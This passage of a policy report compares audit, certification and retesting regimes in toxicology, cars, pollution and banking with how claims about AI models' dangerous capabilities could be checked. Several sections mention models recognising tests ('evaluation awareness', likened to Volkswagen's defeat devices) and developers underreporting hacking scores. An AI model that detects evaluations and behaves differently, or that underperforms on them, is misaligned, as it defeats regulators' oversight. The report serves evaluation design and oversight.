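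In a similar case at another company, MDS Pharma Services, the FDA said that "most if not all" of the confirmatory audits, repeat measurements and repeat studies had supported the original conclusions, according to ProPublica's *Double Dose*. The FDA had reason to defend its approvals, and its statement does not separate new studies from audits of the old ones. The claim is still plausible, because a laboratory can falsify the records of a drug that would have passed an honest test, and discovering the fraud shows only that the original evidence was worthless.

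The FDA still uses this remedy. In April 2025, it told generic drug makers whose studies Raptim Research had run to repeat them at a different laboratory (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA uncovers ‘significant’ data integrity concerns at Indian CRO*). Because it leaves the repeat studies to the companies, the agency can order many of them without a large laboratory of its own.

### What does good record-keeping say about the test?

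A laboratory can follow GLP fully and still use a test that cannot detect the harm in question. This was the main criticism in a long dispute about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard plastics and the linings of food cans that can act like the hormone oestrogen. In 2008 the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) were relying mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies, which had found no harm at the levels people consume. Hundreds of academic studies had reported effects on animals at low doses, but the agencies gave these much less weight, mostly because the researchers had not followed GLP.

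Myers and colleagues objected that GLP governs record-keeping, not the quality of a study's design, the skill of its staff or the sensitivity of its measurements. They focused on positive controls, in which researchers give some of the animals a substance already known to cause the effect. If those animals show no effect, the experiment has failed, and finding no effect from BPA means very little. In two of the GLP studies, the positive control was a synthetic oestrogen, and it had no effect on anything the researchers measured. A US expert panel rejected both studies as unusable.

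Myers and colleagues also criticised a newer GLP study by Rochelle Tyl, in which mice responded to a natural oestrogen only at high doses. They calculated that, because BPA is a much weaker oestrogen, the study could not have detected its effects at anything close to human exposure. They added that the mice's prostates weighed over 70% more than in other studies, which suggested that staff had removed surrounding tissue along with them.

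Tyl (2009) replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that the academic studies often used too few animals, measured effects with no established link to disease, or did not give BPA by mouth, the way people consume nearly all of it. Her own two-generation mouse study had 28 animals of each sex in each group. The best-known academic finding, that low doses of BPA enlarge the prostate, came from groups of six or seven males, and two larger studies had failed to reproduce it.

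Tyl answered criticism of the failed positive controls by saying that one of the critics had recommended the dose of synthetic oestrogen and that nobody had ever replicated its supposed effect. Her mice had responded to natural oestrogen at a tenth of the concentration she used as a control, and she had chosen the higher concentration because it produced the fullest range of effects. She also showed that prostates grow with age and that her prostate weights were within the published range, but *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (vom Saal and Myers, 2010) still cited the prostate data as evidence that GLP can be unreliable.

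Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Vom Saal's own laboratory had produced the disputed prostate finding, and according to vom Saal and Myers, the chemical industry had funded all of Tyl's BPA research. The two sides disagreed less about GLP than the titles of their papers suggest. Replying to other critics in *Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) accepted GLP's original purpose of reducing fraud. Tyl relied on GLP but based much of her case on official test guidelines. Several laboratories have to try out the measurements in these guidelines before regulators adopt them. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether those measurements were sensitive enough and whether the low-dose effects were real.

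US government agencies tried to settle this by having both kinds of researcher study the same animals. In the CLARITY-BPA programme, whose main experiment began in 2012, the FDA's research centre ran a two-year GLP study of rats, and university researchers measured other effects in tissues and animals from the same experiment. According to *Consortium-Based Science*, none of the researchers knew which dose an animal had received, because the National Toxicology Program held the codes.

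Researchers disagreed about the results. According to *A comprehensive review on the carcinogenic potential of bisphenol A*, the GLP study found no clear effects of BPA, apart from a possible increase in some lesions at the highest dose. One of the university teams concluded that BPA could raise the risk of prostate cancer in old age. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, which sides with the critics, points to effects of the lowest dose on the brain, prostate, ovary and other organs, some of which appeared in the GLP study. Toxicologists usually doubt an effect that appears at a low dose but not at higher ones, whereas many hormone researchers expect such patterns.

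Regulators still disagree about how much BPA is safe. In 2023 EFSA cut its safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* puts typical intake at under 0.5 millionths of a gram per kilogram, which could be up to 2,500 times EFSA's limit. Agencies in North America, Australia and Asia have concluded that this level poses no significant risk. Sharing the animals and hiding the doses ruled out some explanations for the disagreement, such as different rats or biased measurement, but could not settle which measurements matter.

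### What carries over to AI evaluations

GLP's definition of raw data would work well for AI. To reconstruct the 12-out-of-60 result, an inspector would need much the same records as a process auditor, and software can save them automatically. GLP's rule on corrections also applies directly. If staff rescore a run, the old score should stay in the log beside the new one, along with who changed it, when and why.

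The protocol would be just as useful, because if the developer had written down beforehand how it would treat crashed runs, nobody could have made that choice after seeing the score. GLP lets laboratories amend a protocol as long as they record when and why, so AI developers could still adjust prompts and tools as they discover what a new model can do.

A quality assurance unit could keep a master schedule of every evaluation the developer starts, including those it abandons. This would make it much harder for the developer to run five sets of tasks and report only the lowest score. An internal unit would face pressure from its employer, as in a laboratory, so a regulator would still need the right to inspect the schedule and compare it with an outside source such as cloud bills.

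Developers could also use positive controls, although GLP does not require them. Before reporting that a new model solved only 20% of the hacking tasks, the developer could run the same test on an older model already known to solve half of them. If the older model also scored 20%, the test or scaffold would probably be at fault. This check would have exposed the crashing tool even if it had produced no error messages.

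Other parts of the FDA's system depend on conditions that AI testing lacks. Toxicologists can spend years validating a test because rats change slowly. Tyl describes how laboratories test a new method on known chemicals, publish the results and invite comment before a guideline becomes official. An AI benchmark can become obsolete within months, as ExploitBench did when GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, and a flaw can remain until after developers have advertised their scores, as happened with FrontierMath. A language model may also have seen the test questions in training, a problem that rat studies don't have. Until AI testers have methods that stay valid for longer, an inspector can confirm that a developer followed its protocol but will have no settled standard for judging whether the protocol was sound.

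AI evaluations also have no close equivalent to stored specimens. Cetero's clients could measure old blood samples again, and the CLARITY-BPA researchers could check the same rats' tissues for effects that the GLP study had not measured. A checker can rescore an AI transcript but cannot use it to find out how the model would have done with better tools. A saved checkpoint is more useful, and unlike blood it does not decay. But the regulator would have to make the developer keep it, along with the scaffold and the test environment, and any new result would come from a new run.

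## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate say about a developer's evaluations?

Certifiers of management systems work at a more general level than the FDA's inspectors, who open the records of particular studies. A management system is an organisation's documented policies, roles and review routines for one area of its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is a standard for managing AI in this way. A company that passes an outside audit against the standard gets a certificate, which means that the auditor found such a system in place and working, but the company could still have published a wrong score for its latest model.

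### What the standard requires

The main text of ISO (2023) describes how to run such a system. A company decides which activities the system covers. Its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess risks, including effects on people outside the company, set objectives and carry out their plans. The company then monitors the results, audits itself, has senior managers review the findings and corrects what went wrong. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes this as a plan-do-check-act cycle for the whole organisation rather than a close look at specific AI applications. ISO's standards for quality management and information security have the same structure, so a company that already follows one of them can extend its existing system.

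An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risk. Companies do not have to adopt all of them, but each must write a "statement of applicability" that explains which controls it has included or left out. AI Verify Foundation (2024), a Singapore organisation that works on AI testing, lists seven that follow an AI system from its specification to its event logs. Several controls bear on evaluations:

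| Control | What the company must do | What an auditor might find for the hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Document how it tests its AI systems and when it uses each kind of test | A written procedure for the 60 tasks |
| Impact assessment | Assess and document possible effects on individuals and society | A discussion of who could suffer if the model helped attackers |
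| Technical documentation | Decide what documents users, partners and authorities need, and supply them | The section of the model report that gives the 20% score |
| Operation and monitoring | Monitor the system after release | A process for spotting hackers among the users |
| Event logs | Keep logs at least while the system is in use | Logs of customers' use, but not necessarily of test runs |

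These controls leave nearly all the detail to the company. According to Cyberday's *A.6.2.4*, a software vendor's summary of the control on verification and validation, the company specifies how and when to apply its tests. NIST matched a final draft of the standard against its own voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It paired this control with items such as documenting test sets and metrics and checking whether the metrics work. The subjects overlap, but a company can meet the ISO control without doing everything on NIST's list. ISO has been drafting separate guidance on how to verify and validate AI systems (iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3*), which was still unpublished in April 2026.

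The standard's definitions also measure a company mostly against its own plans. Data has "quality" if it meets the organisation's requirements for a specific context. "Effectiveness" is the extent to which planned activities took place and achieved the planned results. Suppose the imaginary developer's written procedure requires staff to score crashed runs as failures. Staff who scored the 12 crashed runs that way followed the procedure, and a certifier would have no rule about crashed runs to cite against them. A careful auditor might still ask whether the developer had considered the risk of underestimating its model.

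### How a company gets certified

ISO and IEC write the standard but do not audit anyone. Private certifiers do that, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The company chooses its certifier and pays for the audit. The general rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for certifiers of every kind of management system, and the process runs as follows:

1. The company and the certifier agree on the scope, which states the activities, products and sites that the certificate will cover.
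2. In the stage 1 audit, the certifier reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for a full audit.
3. In stage 2, auditors interview staff, watch work in progress and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe.
4. People at the certifier who did not take part in the audit decide whether to issue the certificate. The company must first correct any major failure to meet the standard. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.
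5. The certifier returns for a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year.
6. The certificate expires after three years unless the company passes a recertification audit.

Because auditors only sample the records, they are more likely to find a repeated mistake than a single one. Suppose the imaginary developer ran 40 evaluations last year, and the auditor picks three at random to follow through the records. The chance that the hacking test is among them is 7.5%. But if the developer scored crashed runs as failures in 20 of the 40 evaluations, the chance of picking at least one of those is 88%. The auditor would still have to notice the crashes and understand why they mattered.

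That takes some knowledge of AI, which the general rules do not cover. ISO (2025), the text of ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements on staff competence, conflicts of interest and audit length for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO's final draft of that standard spread the necessary expertise across the audit team, since one person might not have it all. It tied the length of an audit to the number of people who work on the client's AI systems. It also barred certifiers from advising the same clients on managing AI, data protection or risk, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits, even under another name.

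These are sensible rules, and stricter in one respect than the arrangements between METR and Anthropic, because a certifier with close ties to a client has to answer to an accreditation body. But the client still pays, and can switch certifiers if it dislikes how an audit went. The market is also new, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) gives as a reason for specific competence criteria in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). BSI became the first certifier under the UK's accreditation scheme for ISO/IEC 42001 only in January 2026.

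### Who holds a certificate, and for what?

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO published the rules for certifiers. Schellman, a US firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it for "our AI management system". The announcement does not specify which products or teams the system covers, and refers readers to the certificate on the company's website. The announcement describes the certificate as independent validation of a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring".

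Other developers have been more specific about scope. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist) gives the scope as the management system for IBM's Granite language models. The same firm, Schellman, finished the process in under three months and found no failures to meet the standard. Salesforce holds a certificate for Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI.

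Microsoft's certificate, issued by the firm Mastermind, covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service through which customers use AI models. Enterprise AI World notes that the service includes OpenAI's models. The certified management system is Microsoft's, so the certificate does not show that anyone has checked how OpenAI tests its models, though a customer could easily think it does.

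In August 2026 CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, also named Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and OpenAI as certificate holders, and noted that the large technology companies had certified parts of their AI operations. It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In November its *Trust Portal* listed four ISO certifications for security and privacy, but not that one. The portal is for ChatGPT services, so a certificate for another part of the company might not appear there.

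Anyone using a certificate as evidence about a particular evaluation therefore has to read its scope first. A certificate for a customer-service product is irrelevant to the 12 out of 60 if a separate research team ran the hacking test. Even a certificate for the whole company would be weak evidence for one number. Anthropic had already announced its certificate when METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A company can have good routines for managing AI and still make that mistake.

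### What a certificate leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum or maximum score for a model, and the certifier does not have to run the model. CEPA calls the certificate "AI's first global trust mark" but adds that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate or that people cannot misuse Claude. The general rules for certifiers prohibit companies from putting a management-system mark on a product or on a laboratory's test report. A developer that printed the mark beside its hacking score would arguably break the rule on test reports.

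Two older kinds of approval come closer to checking whether a test result is right. In accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory is competent to run specific tests, and its assessors watch staff carry some of them out. The laboratory has to validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty in its results, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. If it states that a product passed, it needs a rule for how uncertainty affects the verdict. A laboratory that reported a result of 20% as below a 25% threshold would have to explain how it treated an interval that ran from 12% to 32%.

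In product certification under ISO/IEC 17065, the certifier evaluates the product itself against published requirements, usually by testing a sample, and may later test more samples from the factory or from shops.

| Approval | What the outsider assesses | What it would add to the 12 out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's management of AI | Evidence that the developer has testing procedures and generally follows them |
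| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | A laboratory's competence in named tests | Evidence that the testers can run this kind of test and report its uncertainty properly |
| ISO/IEC 17065 certificate | A product, against set requirements | Evidence that this model met a published limit |

ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certifier to use a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicating work, so the certificate can support a product approval. The other things needed to approve a product are mostly missing for dangerous abilities. Laboratories can earn accreditation only for methods they can validate, and product certifiers need a requirement to test against, but nobody has settled which tasks should measure hacking ability or what score is acceptable. Government institutes have run the same AI tests in joint exercises that resemble the comparisons accredited laboratories take part in, and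 they found the kinds of disagreements those comparisons are meant to reveal.

### The certifier and the breast implants

The best-known failure of this kind of checking involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that needed a European certifier's approval to sell its silicone breast implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which examined PIP's quality system and the design documents for the implants. The documents described an approved medical silicone. In March 2010, after French surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, the French regulator inspected the factory and found that most PIP implants made since 2001 contained a cheaper, unapproved gel. About 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A British government review in 2012 found that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other implants, but found no evidence of a long-term danger to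 health.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times over roughly a decade and announced every visit. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved gel from the inspectors. In 2013 a court in Marseille convicted him of fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. TÜV Rheinland had never looked at PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that the law then in force gave certifiers no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. A certifier had to take all necessary steps only once it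 had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from a certifier that failed in its duties. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The ruling is reasonable on its own terms, because the certifier had done what the law required. It also shows that the law is weak against companies that keep false records. Those records give the certifier no evidence of a problem, so the certifier never has to look harder.

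European lawmakers responded by changing the certifier's job. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, which EU lawmakers adopted two months after the ruling, made them compulsory, though only once every five years. At these audits the certifier must test a sample of the devices, or of the production process, against the approved documents. It may take samples from the market in addition or instead. For the riskiest devices, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the amounts the company bought match the number of devices it made.

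Each of these rules has an equivalent for AI evaluations. A certifier could request logs without notice, so that staff have no time to tidy them. It could spot-check reported scores, as auditors test a sample of devices, and compare cloud bills with reported runs, as they compare silicone purchases with finished implants. ISO/IEC 42001 certification requires none of these checks, so a developer that wanted to mislead its certifier would be in roughly the position PIP was in before 2010.

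### Do certified companies do better?

PIP was an extreme case, and certificates might still be useful if certified companies usually performed better. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be good evidence of this, but researchers have studied older management-system standards.

The clearest positive result concerns workplace safety. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used records from several large certifiers and US government injury data to compare workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a safety standard that ISO has since replaced, with similar uncertified ones. Workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek certification, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

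Results for quality management are less relevant to safety. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001, the general quality standard, with similar companies that had not. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

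Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, have found mixed results. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, examined more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones cut their pollution more than the others, after controlling for past emissions and violations. Facilities reported these emissions themselves, so some of the difference could come from changes in reporting. Barla (2007) followed 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec and found that certification did not consistently reduce water pollution and that results varied widely between plants.

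Companies in these studies chose whether to get certified, and the ones that did may have had better managers or been about to invest in improvements anyway. Matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it. The reason for the difference may not matter to a customer choosing a supplier, since a certificate that attracts careful companies is still a sign of a careful company. It matters more to a regulator, because if the law required every developer to have a certificate, careless developers would get one too, and only the improvement that certification itself causes would remain.

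The outcomes are also very different from the accuracy of a safety test. An injured worker is easier to notice than an underestimate of a model's hacking ability, so a safety manager gets regular feedback on whether the system works. If a 20% improvement did carry over to evaluations, which nobody has shown, a developer that would otherwise have published ten faulty results would still publish eight.

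### The European Union's own standard

The EU's AI Act requires a quality management system from companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under Article 17, the quality management system must include written procedures for testing before, during and after development. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published EN 18286, a standard for meeting this requirement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard to support implementation of the Act.

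EN 18286 has a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, this presumption took effect for EN 18286 on October 14, 2026. The European bodies also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard this year, and iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) is the Slovenian edition, but that adoption does not create the same presumption.

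The two standards overlap in subjects such as documentation and responsibilities, and CEPA expects many companies to adopt both, but they differ in purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can include a risk to the company's own plans, and lets the company set its own scope. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and a provider cannot leave a high-risk system out of its quality management for convenience.

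Companies have some time before they need the European standard. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, and CEPA gives the new dates as 2027 and 2028.

Even then, EN 18286 will do little to check the kind of claim the imaginary developer makes. A quality management standard governs how a company organises its testing, although other parts of the Act let some certifiers run tests themselves. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. A developer that reports the hacking ability of such a model would need a quality system under Article 17 only if it also provided a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants.

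## Do independent retests change what companies report?

Certifiers of management systems rarely recheck a company's numbers, but regulators of pollution, cars and banks sometimes do. The best evidence on whether rechecking makes companies' reports more accurate comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.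 The regulator trusted the reports so little that its reviews were mostly a formality.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, chosen at random. For 2009 and 2010, those plants had a different system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no control over the fee.
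- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also remeasured pollution at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors.

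Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a pollutant to be within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were at 75% to 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have made up numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors putting 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%.

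About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

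The plants got all the new rules together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. They doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the remeasurements. They also warn that the effects could fade after two years if, for example, the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

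The findings about who chooses and pays the auditor are relevant to AI, since developers usually choose their own outside evaluators. Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the first year and they all did much the same job. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing, and that probably applies to AI too.

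AI results are also harder to check by remeasuring. The engineers used the same standard methods as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. But a regulator that reran the imaginary developer's 60 hacking tasks could get 17 successes instead of 12 by chance.

### Hyundai, Kia and fuel economy

US carmakers test their own cars for fuel economy and pollution, using procedures set by the EPA. According to EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates*, the agency retests about 15% of models each year, using pre-production cars that the makers supply. It also tests some cars already on the road. These checks rarely found misstated fuel economy. The Los Angeles Times (2012) counted only two cases between 2000 and autumn 2012.

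That year, owners of the Hyundai Elantra complained that their cars got worse mileage than the label stated. *Hyundai, Kia to Pay 900,000 Owners for Misstated Fuel Economy* (2012) reports that the EPA confirmed the problem and then widened its inquiry to other cars from Hyundai and its sister company, Kia. The two companies had overstated the fuel economy of about 900,000 vehicles, or 35% of those they had sold from the 2011 to 2013 model years. They agreed to correct the labels and reimburse the owners. Most ratings fell by one or two miles per gallon, but the highway rating for one Kia Soul model fell from 34 to 28.

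In 2014 the companies settled a lawsuit over the same cars' greenhouse gas emissions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*, they paid a $100 million penalty, gave up emission credits worth over $200 million, and agreed to spend about $50 million on preventing further violations. The government alleged that they had picked favourable results from a large number of tests instead of using the average. The imaginary developer would do the same if it ran five sets of hacking tasks and published the lowest score.

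Repeating the official test is not always enough to catch this kind of error. In the laboratory, a car drives on rollers set to match its "road load", the combined force of air drag, tyre resistance and drivetrain friction. If the maker reports too low a figure for road load, the car gets a better result, even when a regulator repeats the test with that figure. The EPA therefore began auditing road loads as well. Its inspector general credits those audits with leading to the $100 million penalty (*EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating*, 2018). An AI regulator that reuses the developer's scaffold can likewise reproduce errors the scaffold causes.

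Other makers corrected their labels too. Ford told the EPA it had found an error in its own figures, and after retesting, it relabelled six models, cutting the combined figure for one Lincoln hybrid from 45 miles per gallon to 38. EPA audits led to smaller corrections for Mini and Mercedes cars. This fits the idea that retesting makes companies more careful, but it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because, without a comparison group, we can't tell whether Ford would have come forward anyway.

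The Hyundai case also depended on car owners, who buy fuel every week and notice when the label overstates fuel economy. AI regulators may not get the same help from customers. Customers may notice that a model is worse at programming than its developer claimed, but they are unlikely to complain that it is better at hacking than reported, especially if they are using it to hack.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

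While the EPA was correcting Hyundai's labels, it was missing a much more serious deception by Volkswagen. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the US with software that recognised the official emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure (Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*). The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them in normal driving, when some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

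None of the official checks caught Volkswagen's "defeat devices", software that recognised emissions tests. Carmakers have to test some customers' cars after sale, and the EPA tests a few dozen more each year, but neither programme found the problem, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). European governments do more of their own testing before a car goes on sale, and they missed it too. More retests would not have helped, because the software would have recognised those as well.

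Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned them to study three diesel cars: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The BMW was able to meet the limits, so harsh road tests alone could not explain the Volkswagen results. Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and offered a recall. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation (California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). In 2017 it agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, a total of about $7,300 per car.

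The EPA told its inspector general that diesels had been too small a part of the market to justify extra attention, that Volkswagen had hidden the software, and that the agency had relied entirely on the standard tests. Outside experts added that people had assumed penalties and damage to a company's reputation would deter fraud. Volkswagen had already been caught in 1974 for failing to disclose devices that altered the emission controls on about 25,000 cars.

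The EPA now adds "special testing" to the standard tests. It varies the official driving pattern, uses new ones, and measures emissions on the road with portable equipment, without telling carmakers exactly which methods it will use. By January 2017, this testing had led the EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in some Jeeps and Ram trucks. Investigators also found that some Volkswagen group petrol cars shifted gears differently during the test, which inflated their fuel economy figures.

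An AI regulator could similarly vary its tests without notice, which would expose a developer that had trained its model only on the known questions. This would help less with evaluation awareness, because nobody has a list of the signals a language model uses to recognize a test, so a regulator could remove several and still leave others.

Investigators also have no close equivalent of the road test for checking dangerous abilities. They can read records of ordinary use to see how a model behaves, but customers seldom ask it to attack a power grid, so the records would show little about whether it could.

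### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Riskier loans require more capital. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate this risk if supervisors had approved the models. This was closer to a process audit than a rerun, since supervisors checked the models but the banks produced the estimates.

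Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether this worked in Germany. Banks moved to the new system one group of loans at a time. Two banks might therefore lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, while the estimate affected the capital requirement of only one of them. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't.

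Losses on the loans with lower estimates were similar to or higher than losses on the other loans. The banks also charged similar or higher interest rates on them, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates.

The bias was largest where a bank had the most to gain, for example when it was short of capital. It was worst for loans made after the reform, and there was no sign that banks had lowered their estimates for existing borrowers. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result, but they accept that other explanations are possible. Supervisors would have struggled to spot the bias because many banks had more than 100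 models with thousands of parameters.

*Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, by Plosser and Santos, found a similar pattern in loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans, especially if the loans were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. In an earlier version of the paper, the difference in the estimated chance of default was as large as one percentage point across a bank's portfolio.

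A developer whose model is close to the 25% threshold is in much the same position as a bank that is short of capital. Its staff make many small choices about prompts, tools and crashed runs, and these could push the score down without anyone inventing data. The bank studies also show how a regulator could detect bias without running any tests, by comparing several parties' estimates of the same thing. At present this would rarely work for AI, because developers and outsiders seldom publish results for the same model on the same test.

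The US Federal Reserve goes further and uses its own models every year to estimate how large banks would cope with a severe recession. The results affect how much capital the banks need. The 2026 test covers 32 banks in a scenario with 10% unemployment and a fall of about 30% in house prices (RegReport, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has said that large banks' capital rose from 5% of their risk-weighted assets to 12% or more after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the stress test "directly contributed" to the rise (GARP, an association of risk managers, 2026). Regulators also tightened other capital rules in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the test.

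The regulator's models can be wrong too. In December 2024 critics in the industry sued the Federal Reserve over how it ran its stress test. In Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, these critics argue that flaws in the models made capital requirements swing unnecessarily. The Federal Reserve proposed in late 2025 to publish the models for comment, and in February 2026 it left capital requirements unchanged so it could first correct any faults the comments revealed.

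Barr opposed the proposal partly because banks could game published models and move into riskier assets (FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). GARP quotes the reply that supervisors can watch for this in their regular examinations. An AI regulator deciding whether to keep its hacking test secret would face the same trade-off.

### How many results does a regulator need to retest?

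Retesting everything is expensive, so regulators usually check a sample. Suppose a developer reports 40 results, of which four are wrong, and the regulator retests eight at random. It misses the problem only if all four wrong results are among the 32 that it leaves alone. The chance of that is

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39,

so it has about a 61% chance of catching at least one. If only one result is wrong, the chance is 8 in 40, or 20%. The table shows how the chance changes with the number of wrong results and the number of retests, assuming that a retest always reveals a wrong result.

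| Wrong results out of 40 | 4 retests | 8 retests | 20 retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 76% |
| 4 | 36% | 61% | 95% |
| 8 | 61% | 86% | over 99% |

Like a certifier's sample, a spot check can easily miss a single false result. The regulator would have to retest 38 of the 40 to have a 95% chance of finding it. This matters for AI because a developer may need to distort only the result closest to a threshold.

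A large penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. If a company cares only about money and has a 20% chance of getting caught, it will expect to lose by reporting a false result only if getting caught costs more than five times the gain. If the regulator also takes back the gain, the fine itself would need to be more than four times the gain.

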